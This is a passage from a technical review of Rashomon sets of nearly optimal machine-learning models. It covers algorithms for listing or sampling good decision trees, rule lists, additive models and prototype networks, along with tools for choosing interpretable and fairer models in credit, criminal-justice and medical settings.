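Here n is the number of cases and B is the largest possible difference between the two models' losses on one case, which is 1 for right-or-wrong loss. At a 5% risk, the extra tolerance is 7.7 points with 1,000 cases and 0.8 points with 100,000. The formula is very conservative because it allows for models that disagree on every case.

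Advice on the tolerance differs partly because people use the models for different purposes:

- *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) uses a relative tolerance and suggests basing it on the increase in risk that is acceptable in practice.
- *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests a tolerance much smaller than the gap between training and test error, but otherwise as large as permitted, to give more choice.
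- *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) uses the good models as a committee that decides which records to label next. In its example, the models' average test accuracy rose until ε reached 0.016 and then fell, so it recommends 0.016. This makes sense for a committee, but someone who will deploy one model has little reason to maximise the average.
- *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) recommends the highest tolerance that a company can accept when it is looking for a less discriminatory algorithm.

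*Be Intentional About Fairness!* also warns that a model chosen at random from the good ones may be as inaccurate as the tolerance allows. In its analysis, the number of good models is B^N, where N is the number of people and B rises from 1 at zero tolerance to 2 at a large one. With 1,000 people, raising the tolerance enough to move B from 1.10 to 1.11 multiplies the number of good models by about 8,500, so most of them are close to the limit.

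### Listing every good tree

With 20 yes-or-no variables, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ decision trees of depth up to four, far too many to test one by one. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presented TreeFARMS, the first algorithm to list all the good trees on real data.

1. **Prepare the data.** The developer turns each variable into yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant has more than three late payments.
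2. **Find the best score.** An existing program called GOSDT finds the tree with the lowest score, with λ as the penalty for each leaf.
3. **Set the limit.** If the best score is 0.30 and ε is 10%, every tree with a score up to 0.33 is good.
4. **Calculate lower bounds.** TreeFARMS builds trees from the top. For each unfinished tree, it calculates the lowest score that any completion could have, assuming at first that the unfinished parts will make no mistakes.
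5. **Prune.** If this lower bound is above the limit, no completion can be good, so TreeFARMS discards the unfinished tree and everything that could grow from it.
6. **Store the rest.** TreeFARMS saves the parts that good trees have in common only once.

Suppose λ is 0.01 and an unfinished tree has five leaves. The finished leaves misclassify 26% of all applicants, so the lower bound is 0.26 + 0.05 = 0.31, and TreeFARMS keeps the tree. But some applicants in the unfinished part may have identical answers and different outcomes. No tree can separate them, so any tree must misclassify at least those with the less common outcome. If these mistakes affect another 3% of all applicants, the bound rises to 0.34 and TreeFARMS can discard the tree. TreeFARMS also checks one split ahead, because each new leaf adds 0.01 to the score.

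The storage method matters because the list can be huge. Two trees may split differently at the top and still send the same group of applicants to some branch. TreeFARMS solves the problem for that group once and stores the solutions by score. There are only about as many possible scores as there are records, so many trees share one. If a branch has 1,000 suitable left parts and 1,000 suitable right parts, the program can store 2,000 parts and the links between them instead of a million separate trees. On COMPAS, a λ of 0.005 and a tolerance of 15% give about 10¹² good trees, which is too many to hold in memory, but TreeFARMS can still draw a uniform random sample from them.

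Xin and colleagues needed such a list to learn how few of the good trees the usual methods find. On the small data set Monk 2, TreeFARMS found about 100 million good trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, BART, which samples trees at random, found 488 distinct trees. Other methods found about 20,000, and most of the trees from these methods were not good.

A list can also remain useful after small changes to the data. Suppose the best score is 0.30 and the developer removes 1% of the records. Xin and colleagues prove that a list with a tolerance of about 12% on the full data contains every tree within 5% of the best on the reduced data. The developer can then filter the old list instead of making a new one.

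The list is complete only for the questions, maximum depth and leaf penalty the developer chose. If the developer left out the question "more than five late payments?", no tree on the list will contain it.

### Faster lists of trees

TreeFARMS needs a tolerance in advance. If it is too large, the program may run out of memory, and if it is too small, the list may be almost empty. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) solves this with SORTD, a program that lists trees from best to worst. A developer can ask for the best 10,000 trees, or stop the program at any time and keep the trees found so far.

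SORTD keeps sorted lists of solutions for the left and right sides of each split. In one example, the best left and right parts each add 0.10 to the score, so the best tree scores 0.20. The next-best right part adds 0.32 and the next-best left part adds 0.40. The second tree therefore combines 0.10 and 0.32 to score 0.42, and the alternative, which scores 0.50, waits in a queue. SORTD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS in tests on 30 data sets and used up to ten times less memory. A developer who stops at a fixed number of trees should still report the last tree's score, because it is in effect their tolerance.

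Other methods are faster because they do not guarantee a complete list. RESPLIT, from *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025), first uses quick, greedy completions to find promising upper parts of trees. It then runs TreeFARMS at the ends of their branches.

*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents PRAXIS. For each possible split, PRAXIS uses a fast algorithm, called the proxy, to complete the tree with a reasonable subtree on each side. If the two subtrees' scores add up to more than the limit, PRAXIS discards the split. When it later finds a better subtree on one side, it gives the other side a larger share of the limit and searches there again.

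TreeFARMS judges each split by the lowest score it could have, so it never discards a good tree. PRAXIS uses a proxy whose score comes from an actual tree, and a better tree may exist. Suppose the limit is 330 mistakes, counting each leaf penalty as extra mistakes. The proxy finds trees with 180 on the left and 160 on the right, so PRAXIS discards the split because the total is 340. If the best tree on the left has only 165, a total of 325 was possible, and PRAXIS has missed at least one good tree. Every tree it does return is within the limit.

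Heile and colleagues compared the four methods with a tolerance of 3%, a leaf penalty of 0.02 and a maximum depth of five. The table below gives the running time and peak memory for some of their data sets. A dash means the method did not finish within 90 hours or 200 GB.

| Data | Rows | Yes-or-no variables | TreeFARMS | SORTD | RESPLIT | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 s, 3.7 GB | 7 s, 0.2 GB | 12 s, 0.2 GB | 0.1 s, 0.1 GB |
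| Home-equity credit | 2,502 | 65 | – | 52 s, 0.3 GB | 9 s, 0.2 GB | 0.4 s, 0.1 GB |
| Taxi | 1,224,158 | 27 | 13 s, 2.9 GB | 6 min, 3.3 GB | 32 s, 2.0 GB | 1 s, 0.9 GB |
| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | – | 18 h, 14.3 GB | 39 min, 4.4 GB | 26 s, 0.2 GB |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | – | 34 h, 22.0 GB | 43 min, 2.8 GB | 35 s, 0.3 GB |
| Madeline | 3,140 | 451 | – | – | 37 h, 26.6 GB | 50 min, 29.1 GB |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | – | – | – | 40 min, 21.5 GB |

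PRAXIS was the fastest on every data set in the table, and where another method also finished, it was roughly 10 to 90 times faster than the next-fastest one. TreeFARMS was faster than SORTD on the taxi data, finishing in 13 seconds against SORTD's six minutes, possibly because TreeFARMS can detect when different questions select the same records and SORTD can't.

PRAXIS found nearly all the good trees on problems where an exact method could list them all. With a leaf penalty of 0.02, it found every good tree on 20 of 22 data sets and over 99% on the other two. With a penalty of 0.005, the lowest average was 98.4%. On larger problems, nobody knows the full list, but PRAXIS did much better than RESPLIT. On two of them, it found more than a million trees better than RESPLIT's best.

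A recall of 98% is good enough for most summaries of the set. It is less adequate for finding a rare tree, because the missing trees are those that the proxy estimated poorly, and they could have unusual properties. The developer can check for missing trees by running PRAXIS again with a higher limit and then filtering the result.

Some questions about the good models can be answered without listing them. *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (2026) checks whether a decision meets its target for every good tree by searching for the best tree under which the decision would miss that target.

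### Rule lists, additive models and point scores

A rule list is a chain of if-then rules that ends with a default. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (Mata, Kanamori and Arimura, 2022) presents CorelsEnum, which extends lists one rule at a time and keeps all those within the tolerance. On the COMPAS dataset, it found all 23,354 good lists of up to three rules in about 1,000 seconds. An older method found only 40 before reaching its 6,000-second time limit.

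That search used an absolute tolerance of 15 percentage points. Two competing lists shown in the paper have accuracies of 62.5% and 60.9%, so some of the 23,354 lists are probably little better than a coin flip. The results are more useful at a tolerance of one point, where the good lists had an ambiguity of 29% and a discrepancy of 11%. Even very short lists can therefore conflict about many people. Marx and colleagues found 44% and 17% for linear models on COMPAS data at the same tolerance.

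Sparse additive models have continuous weights, so there are infinitely many possible models. But once the developer has fixed the variables and the cut points, the good models form a single region around the best set of weights. Heile and colleagues describe a method by Zhong and colleagues that approximates this region and samples models from it. The developer has to repeat this process for other choices of variables.

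FasterRisk produces a collection of accurate point-score models with whole-number weights, but is not guaranteed to find all of them. Rudin and colleagues report that TreeFARMS, the additive method and FasterRisk take minutes on most problems of reasonable size.

### Using one list for several metrics

Accuracy can be misleading when an outcome is rare, so a developer may prefer another metric. The F1 score combines the share of flagged people who have the outcome with the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags. Balanced accuracy averages the model's accuracy among people with the outcome and its accuracy among people without it. Xin and colleagues prove that a list of trees based on accuracy contains every tree that does well on these metrics, if the list's limit is high enough.

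The reasoning for F1 is short if one ignores the leaf penalty. Let e be the error rate, q the share of people with the outcome, a the share of all people who are false alarms, and b the share whom the model misses. Then

1 − F1 = e / (2q + a − b).

Since e = a + b, the difference a − b cannot be larger than e. If 1 − F1 is at most δ, it follows that e ≤ δ(2q + e), and therefore

e ≤ 2qδ / (1 − δ).

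If 20% of borrowers default, every tree with an F1 score of at least 0.70 has an error rate of at most 0.12 / 0.70, or about 17%. A list of all trees with error rates up to that limit therefore includes all of these trees.

For balanced accuracy, the limit on the error rate is 2 × (share of the larger class) × δ. The larger class in the FICO data has 52% of the cases, so every tree with a balanced accuracy of at least 70% has an error rate of at most 31%. If only 20% of people default, the limit rises to 48%. Predicting that nobody defaults already gives an error rate of 20%, so a list of all trees with error rates up to 48% would be enormous. In that case, it's better to list trees by balanced accuracy directly, which SORTD can do because balanced accuracy only weights the two kinds of mistake differently.

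### Sampling when listing is impossible

Listing every model within the tolerance is infeasible for neural networks, boosted trees and most other complex models. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* divides the available methods into listing, sampling and searching for models with a desired property, and notes that sampling can handle larger problems but doesn't find every model. A developer who samples produces many candidates, which can be done in several ways, then measures their loss and rejects those outside the tolerance.

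**New random seeds.** Heilmann and colleagues call retraining from different random starting points the most common approach. It can find only models that the training method tends to reach, and ordinary training does not favor models that are slightly less accurate but have a smaller disparity. What the seed controls also matters, because experiments by Apicella and colleagues suggest that a sample of models trained from the same starting weights may understate how much good models conflict.

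**Bootstrap samples.** The developer draws records at random with replacement and trains a model on each new sample. Many of these models are duplicates, and others do well on their own sample but fall outside the tolerance on the original data. Heile and colleagues ran the PRAXIS proxy on bootstrap samples for as long as PRAXIS had taken. On four large data sets, this found at most a small fraction of the good trees that PRAXIS had found.

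In **weight perturbation**, the developer starts with a trained network and changes its weights to alter the predictions as much as possible while keeping accuracy within the tolerance. This is a good way to look for conflicting predictions, but it explores only the area around one network, so it can miss good networks with very different weights.

**Dropout** switches off random neurons, usually during training. If the developer keeps it on afterwards, each random pattern gives a slightly different model. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses this method because it takes much less computation than retraining or weight perturbation. But all the models are reduced versions of the same network, so they probably behave like it in many ways.

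A small sample of models can estimate typical disagreement well but still miss the models that disagree most. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that small sets of models closely matched the level of disagreement among about two million trees from TreeFARMS. The models need to be varied, so the paper changed both the training data and the settings. In the COMPAS study by Marx and colleagues, however, the retrained models revealed less than a quarter of the true ambiguity.

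### Searching across kinds of model

All these methods start with one kind of model, but Ewald and colleagues search several kinds at once. They call the result a CASHomon set, after the "combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization" (CASH) problem. Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses before training, such as the depth of a tree or the number of neurons.

In their tests, they drew 8,000 combinations of settings for each kind of model, up to 48,000 in total. Training and cross-validating all of them would normally take too long. Their algorithm, TruVarImp, tests a few and uses the results to predict the loss of the others, along with a range of uncertainty for each prediction. It then repeats three steps:

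1. It marks a combination as good or bad if the whole range of its predicted loss is clearly on one side of the limit.
2. It updates the limit, which is uncertain at first because nobody yet knows the loss of the best model.
3. It tests the combination that will most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the limit and the undecided combinations.

On average, TruVarImp identified the good combinations more accurately than random testing and several other search methods. On COMPAS, the good set included every kind of model, including 178 boosted models, 66 neural networks and 33 CART trees. These models did better on held-out data than those from TreeFARMS, and their predictions varied more. On most other data sets, the TreeFARMS trees' predictions varied more but had worse Brier scores.

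Each combination of settings produces one fitted model, so TruVarImp can't find good models that no combination produces. It can prioritize readable models only by leaving out the other kinds. Ewald and colleagues have not yet studied how the tolerance changes the mix of models.

### Why a sample cannot rule out a better model

Suppose a developer samples 1,000 good models and none has a disparity below five points. If the draws were independent, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the models the sampler produces have a disparity that low, because 0.997^1,000 is about 0.05. But 0.3% of 10¹² trees is three billion, so many such trees could still exist.

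This calculation also covers only the models the sampler produces. If the sampler never reaches some part of the good set, more draws won't help. The developer can report that the search found no fairer model, but can't conclude that none exists. A complete list allows that conclusion for the model class, data and tolerance it covers.

### Neural networks and language models

Lockfisch and colleagues found that validation accuracy was a poor guide to test accuracy within their groups of 50 networks, so picking the network with the best validation score is not a reliable way to choose among them. The network whose settings they had tuned was no better than the others, which differed from it only in the starting weights of their last layer.

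The effect on patients varied greatly. The 50 networks disagreed on only 1.2% of cases for one design trained on blood cell images, but on 50% for another trained on breast ultrasound images. Using a larger network increased agreement when it was more accurate, but made little difference when accuracy hardly changed. On retinal scans, a larger version of one design raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of cases on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points.

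There is much less evidence for language models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. These probabilities converged early in training, then diverged, and later slowly converged again. The second convergence was faster in larger models and never happened in smaller ones. The models' predictions were more similar for common words than for rare ones.

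Differences can also appear when developers adapt an existing model to a new task. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained models on the same extra data, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

These two language-model studies measure the effect of random seeds. They don't set a tolerance and explore the models within it, so they show little about how much equally good language models could vary. A developer who can train only a few models can at least compare them on the property that matters, such as harmfulness, before choosing one.

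### Choosing a method

The data size limits below are rough guides based on the running times above. They change with the tolerance, the leaf penalty and tree depth.

| Model class | Data size | Method | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse trees | Up to about 100 yes-or-no variables and tens of thousands of rows | SORTD | Trees with other cut points or greater depth |
| Sparse trees | Up to about 30 yes-or-no variables and very many rows | TreeFARMS | Trees with other cut points or greater depth |
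| Sparse trees | Hundreds of variables or millions of rows | PRAXIS | The same, plus a few good trees that the proxy misjudges |
| Rule lists of up to three rules | Thousands of rows | CorelsEnum | Longer lists and conditions that the developer did not supply |
| Sparse additive models | Most ordinary tables | Sampling around the best weights | Models with other variables or cut points |
| Point scores | Most ordinary tables | FasterRisk | Good scores outside the collection it returns |
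| Several kinds of model | Small enough to train many models | TruVarImp | Models that none of the tested settings produce |
| Neural networks that are cheap to retrain | Small or medium | New starting weights and bootstrap samples | Models that ordinary training does not reach |
| Neural networks that are costly to retrain | Large | Dropout or weight perturbation | Networks very different from the trained one |
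| Language models | Very large | A few training runs with different seeds | Most of the possible variety |

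## Choosing an interpretable model

Once a developer can list or sample the good models, the next job is to pick one that people can read and use. Rudin and colleagues recommend roughly this order of work:

1. Fit some black-box models and record their accuracy on held-out data.
2. Try to match that accuracy with a modern interpretable method.
3. Let people who know the subject look for flaws in the result.
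4. Search the Rashomon set for a model without those flaws.

For the second step, they suggest starting with FastSparse, a program that fits additive models with few variables. Good trees are harder to find, but taking the candidate questions from a set of boosted trees leaves far fewer combinations to search. If neither kind of model is accurate enough, the developer can try additive models that include pairs of variables.

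### Two readable models for the FICO data

On the FICO credit data, the boosted trees and neural network from the earlier table set a baseline of about 72%. The organisers of the FICO competition assumed that no interpretable model could match this and asked entrants to explain black boxes instead.

The seven-leaf tree from GOSDT, which took 8.1 seconds to find, matches that baseline. It contains six questions, and most applicants answer fewer. FastSparse took 3.15 seconds to fit an additive model that uses 11 of the 23 variables. A loan officer looks up a score for each variable, adds the 11 scores and converts the total into a risk of default. The additive model's test accuracy is 72.3%, and its average accuracy in cross-validation is 72.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. It also ranks applicants about as well as the boosted trees do, since both give a randomly chosen defaulter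 a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter about 79% of the time.

In the additive model, a late payment adds the same amount to the score whatever else is in the file, while in the tree, the effect of one answer depends on the answers before it. Neither is the most accurate model known for these data, since the two-layer additive model reached 73.8% accuracy. A lender would have to decide whether a smaller model is worth losing about 1.4 percentage points.

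### What counts as interpretable

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* distinguishes three meanings of "interpretable". A model is simulatable if a person can understand the whole model and work out its output by hand. It is decomposable if a person can examine each part separately, such as the curve for one variable. It is algorithmically transparent if it follows a clear mathematical rule, even if nobody could do the calculation by hand. The nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from the most similar past cases, is algorithmically transparent, but a person would need thousands of old records to check one prediction.

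The seven-leaf tree is simulatable. The additive model is decomposable, and with 11 variables it is just about simulatable too. Size matters as much as type, because nobody can take in a tree with 500 leaves. Rudin's practical test is whether the model fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. A developer should settle which meaning of interpretability applies before searching, since an auditor with a week can manage a much larger model than a clerk who must explain a refusal over the phone.

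### The interaction bottleneck

A readable model rarely satisfies its users at first, because they can see what is wrong with it. Rudin and colleagues write that "understandable models have understandable flaws". A doctor may notice that predicted risk falls where it should rise, or that the model uses a measurement the clinic often records badly.

Usually, the doctor reports the flaw, and a machine-learning specialist turns the complaint into a new constraint, refits the model and brings back the result. The doctor then finds another flaw. Rudin and colleagues call this the interaction bottleneck. The process is particularly slow because people often can't state their requirements until they see a model that violates them.

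Storing a Rashomon set moves most of the computing to the start. Suppose a lender has 10,000 good trees on file and a loan officer objects to one that predicts repayment for people with no late payments, default for people with two, and repayment again for people with five. A program can keep only the trees in which predicted risk never falls as late payments rise, with the other inputs unchanged, a property called monotonicity. If the officer then asks for trees without a certain variable, the program can filter the remaining trees again. Neither step requires fitting a new model. But filtering can't add models, so if no trees remain, the lender must drop a requirement, widen the tolerance or compute a new set.

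In an April 2026 keynote, Rudin said this approach shifts the bottleneck from optimisation to the interaction between people and machines. That seems right, and it raises the problem of how anyone can look through thousands of models.

### Browsing trees with TimberTrek

*TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for choosing among decision trees. It draws the whole set of trees as a disc of concentric rings. The innermost ring shows the first question in each tree, the next ring shows the second, and so on outwards. Each question has a segment, which is wider when more trees share that question at that point. Clicking on a segment narrows the view to the trees that contain it, and clicking at the outer edge opens a single tree. Users can also filter by accuracy, height, the smallest number of records in a leaf, and the variables used.

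The main example is a set of 1,365 trees for the COMPAS recidivism data, with a tolerance of 5%. More than half of the trees start with a question about prior crimes. A search for trees that never ask about prior crimes finds none, so in this set the variable is indispensable. A search for trees that use neither age nor sex finds 33, about 2.4% of the total. A user can read 33 small trees in an afternoon and attach a note to the chosen one saying why. (Leaving out age and sex does not by itself make a model fair.)

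A second example has 911 trees that predict whether a car is acceptable, with a median accuracy of 92%. Every tree begins with either the number of passengers or the safety rating. The imagined developer picks two trees that use no other features.

Both stories use real data and real trees, but the users are invented, and Wang and colleagues did not test the tool on anyone. The prototype also can't handle many variables, deep trees or outcomes with more than two classes. A demonstration with 1,365 trees is weak evidence for Rudin and colleagues' claim that people can easily explore even hundreds of millions of models if the display organises them well. With a set of 10¹² trees, a developer would have to filter first, or use SORTD, the program from Arslan and colleagues, to list only the best few thousand. Few alternatives exist. *VAR* (2025), which proposes another way to visualise Rashomon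 sets, identifies only a handful of earlier tools.

### Reshaping an additive model

Additive models have continuous weights, so there is no list to filter. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, describe the region of good weights with a formula instead. For a given choice of variables and cut points, the loss near the best weights w* is approximately

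L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*),

where H is a matrix that records how sharply the loss rises in each direction. The models whose loss is within ε of the best then fill an ellipsoid, a stretched ball centred on w*. With a single weight, the condition is |w − w*| ≤ √(2ε/H). If ε is 0.005 and H is 0.04, the weight can move by 0.5 either way. If H is only 0.0004, it can move by 5. Zhong and colleagues use this ellipsoid as a first guess and then adjust it to fill as much of the true region as possible without sticking out.

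The program treats a user's request as a geometry problem. On a diabetes data set, for example, the curve for blood pressure jumped suddenly near 60, and a user might want risk to fall steadily instead. The program looks for the point closest to the ellipsoid's centre at which every step of the curve is no higher than the one before. If this point lies inside the ellipsoid, a good model with that property exists. The search took 0.04 seconds, with a tolerance of 1%.

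Users can also draw the curve they want. Zhong and colleagues tried two ways of removing the jump by hand, and both gave models outside the set. For each, the program found the nearest good model in about 0.002 seconds, and that model still had a small jump. This shows the user how closely a model can match the drawn curve and still fit the data well.

The same method shows which features of a curve deserve attention. In a model for intensive-care patients, one curve had a deep dip at a single value of a measure of lung function. Among 10,000 good models drawn from the ellipsoid, 7,012 had a dip there, and some of the others had an upward jump. Only about 0.012% of the records fall in that range, so the curve's shape there hardly affects the loss. A doctor should not read medical meaning into the dip, and can smooth it out while hardly increasing the loss.

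### Editing with GAM Changer

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool that lets users edit the curves of an additive model with a mouse. They can flatten a section, join two points with a straight line, or make a section rise steadily. The tool recalculates accuracy after each edit and keeps a history, so users can undo a change or record the reason for it.

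Rudin and colleagues recommend the tool for exploring the Rashomon set, but on its own it edits a single model and doesn't keep the edits within the set. Zhong and colleagues point out that the edited model may no longer perform well. They suggest combining the tool with the Rashomon set, so that the program moves each edited model back to the nearest one in the set.

Physicians on the team used GAM Changer to edit real medical models. One model, trained on 14,199 pneumonia patients, predicted that people with asthma were less likely to die, probably because they had received earlier and more intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide on admissions could have sent asthma patients home, so the team removed asthma's effect on the prediction. The model also gave patients over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger, and the team raised their predicted risk to match that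 of slightly younger patients.

The second edit reduced overall accuracy by only 0.0004. It affected 28 patients in the sample, who were disproportionately female, and the model now wrongly classed two of them as likely to die. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of an edit that affects so few people, so it is better to measure the effect on them directly, which the tool allows.

Wang and colleagues also watched seven data scientists edit a loan model for about an hour each. On a seven-point scale, the participants rated the tool an average of 6.14 for ease of use and 7.00 for enjoyment. All seven had seen implausible patterns in models at work. Two had to remove such patterns because lenders must explain refusals to applicants, and the patterns would have made some explanations nonsensical. The participants were volunteers who already used additive models, and their scores measure how much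 they liked the tool, not whether the edited models were better.

### Choosing what one already believes

One of the seven participants worried that anybody behind the model could add whatever relationship they wanted. The participants also disagreed about what to change. In the loan model, the predicted chance of repayment rose as an applicant's debts went from nothing to 3% of income, and fell again above 8%. Five of the seven thought the rise made sense, because people without debts may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five removed it anyway, one because other variables already covered experience, and the other because a lender should not punish people for having no debt. Of the other three, one kept the rise and one wanted to ask a finance expert first.

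People also tend to think better of explanations that match their expectations. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) reports this tendency among its own researchers, who judged an explanation good when the method highlighted the words they would have picked and felt disappointed otherwise. The paper is about language models, so it is only an analogy, but someone browsing 1,365 trees for one that "makes sense" is open to the same bias.

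Every model in a Rashomon set fits the data, which partly limits the influence of users' beliefs. No user of the COMPAS trees, for example, can choose one that ignores prior crimes. But the data barely distinguish the models within the set, so users' beliefs decide which one they choose. Two experts with opposite views could each choose a model that seems to confirm their own. A developer can reduce this danger by writing down the requirements before looking at the models, and by reporting how many of the good models show the opposite pattern to the chosen one.

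The asthma case shows that deferring to the data is not always safer than using domain knowledge. The pattern was probably real in the records, and it would also have appeared in held-out records from the same hospitals. If the effect had been strong enough, a strict accuracy tolerance would have excluded the corrected model. The developers' domain knowledge was right in this case because they knew how the data had come about, which is a better reason to change a model than an odd-looking curve.

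### Extending the approach to images

A small tree can't classify photographs well, so researchers looking for readable image models have mostly worked on neural networks with a more structured final stage. The best-known type is the prototypical-part network, or ProtoPNet. A large network, the backbone, turns patches of the picture into lists of numbers. The next layer compares these with stored prototypes, which are patches from training images, such as the head of a certain bird. The last layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each class. A user can see, for example, that the model classified a bird as an auklet because parts of the picture resembled particular patches from auklet photographs.

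Users can also see when a prototype is bad, for example because it responds to the background. Removing it normally means retraining the model, which may take days and may not work. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) applies the stored-set idea to this problem with a method called Proto-RSet.

The full Rashomon set of such networks is far too complicated to compute. Donnelly and colleagues therefore train one network, freeze its backbone and prototypes, and search only for good sets of last-layer weights. This reduces the problem to a form of logistic regression, and the good models again fill an ellipsoid.

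The matrix H can still be very large. With 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes, the model has 400,000 weights, so H has 160 billion entries and takes up about 640 gigabytes. (The paper says 5.12 terabytes, which appears to be the figure in bits.) Donnelly and colleagues avoid this by letting each prototype count only towards its own class, which leaves 2,000 weights and a matrix of about 16 megabytes. This restriction also makes the model easier to read, because a prototype can never count as evidence for another class.

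To remove a prototype, the program keeps only the models that give it a weight of zero. This slices the ellipsoid with a plane, and the slice is a smaller ellipsoid, so the user can keep removing prototypes in the same way. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, every good model needs that prototype, and the program reports this. Users can also set a minimum weight for a prototype they like, but the remaining set of models is then no longer an ellipsoid, so this step has to come last.

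Removing a prototype also changes the other weights. Suppose two prototypes of one species usually respond to the same birds and each has a weight of 5. Setting one weight to zero would halve the evidence for that species, but raising the other to about 10 would restore it. In a real case, removing one prototype of the least auklet raised the weight of another from 5.0 to 9.0.

**Speed and accuracy.** Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds, cars and dogs with six backbones, which gave 18 combinations. The tolerance was 10% of the best loss. Computing the set took under 20 minutes each time, after up to 72 hours of processor time to find and train the original network. They then removed up to 100 prototypes at random. The networks stayed accurate, and each removal took a few seconds at most. Setting the removed prototypes' weights to zero, without any other change,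 lowered accuracy. Refitting the rest of the last layer with those weights fixed at zero preserved accuracy but took longer than their method.

For a user study, the researchers added a coloured square to every training image of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species, and trained a network that learned to use the squares. Of its 1,509 prototypes, 27 clearly focused on a square. The researchers asked people recruited online to find and remove such prototypes. Of the 51 who finished, the researchers rejected 20 who found too few of the 27 or removed more than two prototypes that came from images without squares. The remaining 31 removed 81 prototypes on average and took about 34 minutes. The researchers then gave each person's list of removed prototypes to three other methods.

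| Method | Computing time | Change in validation accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weights to zero | almost none | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Set to zero, then retrain the last layer with a penalty | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug, which retrains the network | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 ± 0.7 |

Proto-RSet was about 45 times faster than ProtoPDebug and much more predictable. Retraining only the last layer did nearly as well, but its penalty only discourages the use of removed prototypes, and some regained weight in the tests. For one participant who had found all 27, 6.3% of the prototypes in the resulting ProtoPDebug model focused on squares, compared with 0.5% in the Proto-RSet model.

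The study shows that ordinary people can quickly correct a model when they know what to look for, but not that they would discover a flaw nobody had described to them. Removing the bad prototypes did not improve accuracy on the validation images, even though those images had no squares.

Few user studies have tested this approach. TimberTrek had none, GAM Changer had one with seven participants, and Proto-RSet had one with 31, counting only those whose work the researchers accepted. None tested whether people who choose from a Rashomon set end up with better models than people who retrain as usual.

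The researchers also tried Proto-RSet on a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven types. Ten of its 21 prototypes responded to the background or duplicated others. The researchers removed nine of these, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet did not allow them to remove the tenth. When they forced the removal of all ten, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

The model needed this prototype only because the others available could not replace it. The researchers then added 25 random patches from the training images as new prototypes and discarded nine that showed mostly background. After that, they could remove all ten prototypes they had originally targeted. The final model had 27 prototypes and was as accurate as the original. No dermatologists took part, so the case doesn't show whether the remaining prototypes make medical sense.

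Freezing the backbone and prototypes excludes most of the good networks. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that varying only a final linear layer explores a small part of the possibilities, and instead searches for models that represent the concepts themselves differently. A prototype can also mix two visual features, in which case neither keeping nor removing it is right. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) splits such a prototype in two, which requires some retraining but leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

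There is also some doubt about whether these networks are interpretable. A user can see how the similarities add up, but nobody can follow how the backbone determines what counts as similar. Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that such concerns remain. Under the strict definition, which requires that a person can follow the full reasoning, a ProtoPNet is only partly interpretable, although it is much easier to correct than an ordinary network.

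### Readable decisions for some people only

Hybrid interpretable models are also partly readable. They apply a few rules to the people those rules cover and use a black box for everyone else. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) shows one for the COMPAS data. It predicts that people aged 30 or over with three or fewer prior crimes will not reoffend, and that people aged 24 to 30 with more than five will. A random forest decides all other cases, so nobody under 24 gets a readable decision.

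To measure this, Jabbar Zare and colleagues calculated the share of each group that the rules covered and subtracted the lowest share from the highest. If the rules cover 70% of older defendants and 20% of younger ones, the disparity is 50 percentage points. They trained about 10,000 models with each of four methods on COMPAS and two census datasets, and kept those that were nearly as accurate as a reference model. In several cases the disparity came close to 100 points. It was usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three quarters of people. With one of the methods on COMPAS, African-American defendants were generally less likely than other groups to receive a readable decision.

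Chance also affects who gets one. If f is the share of good models whose rules cover a certain person, the arbitrariness for that person is

1 − 2 |f − ½|.

The measure is 0 if the good models all treat the person the same way, 0.2 if 90% of them cover the person, and 1 if they are evenly split. High values were most common when the rules and the black box both handled many cases.

The group disparity was fairly easy to reduce. Jabbar Zare and colleagues changed two of the methods to reject any set of rules with a disparity above five points on the training data. The disparity on test data fell substantially, accuracy stayed about the same, and the lists needed few extra rules. The change made no clear difference to arbitrariness for individuals.

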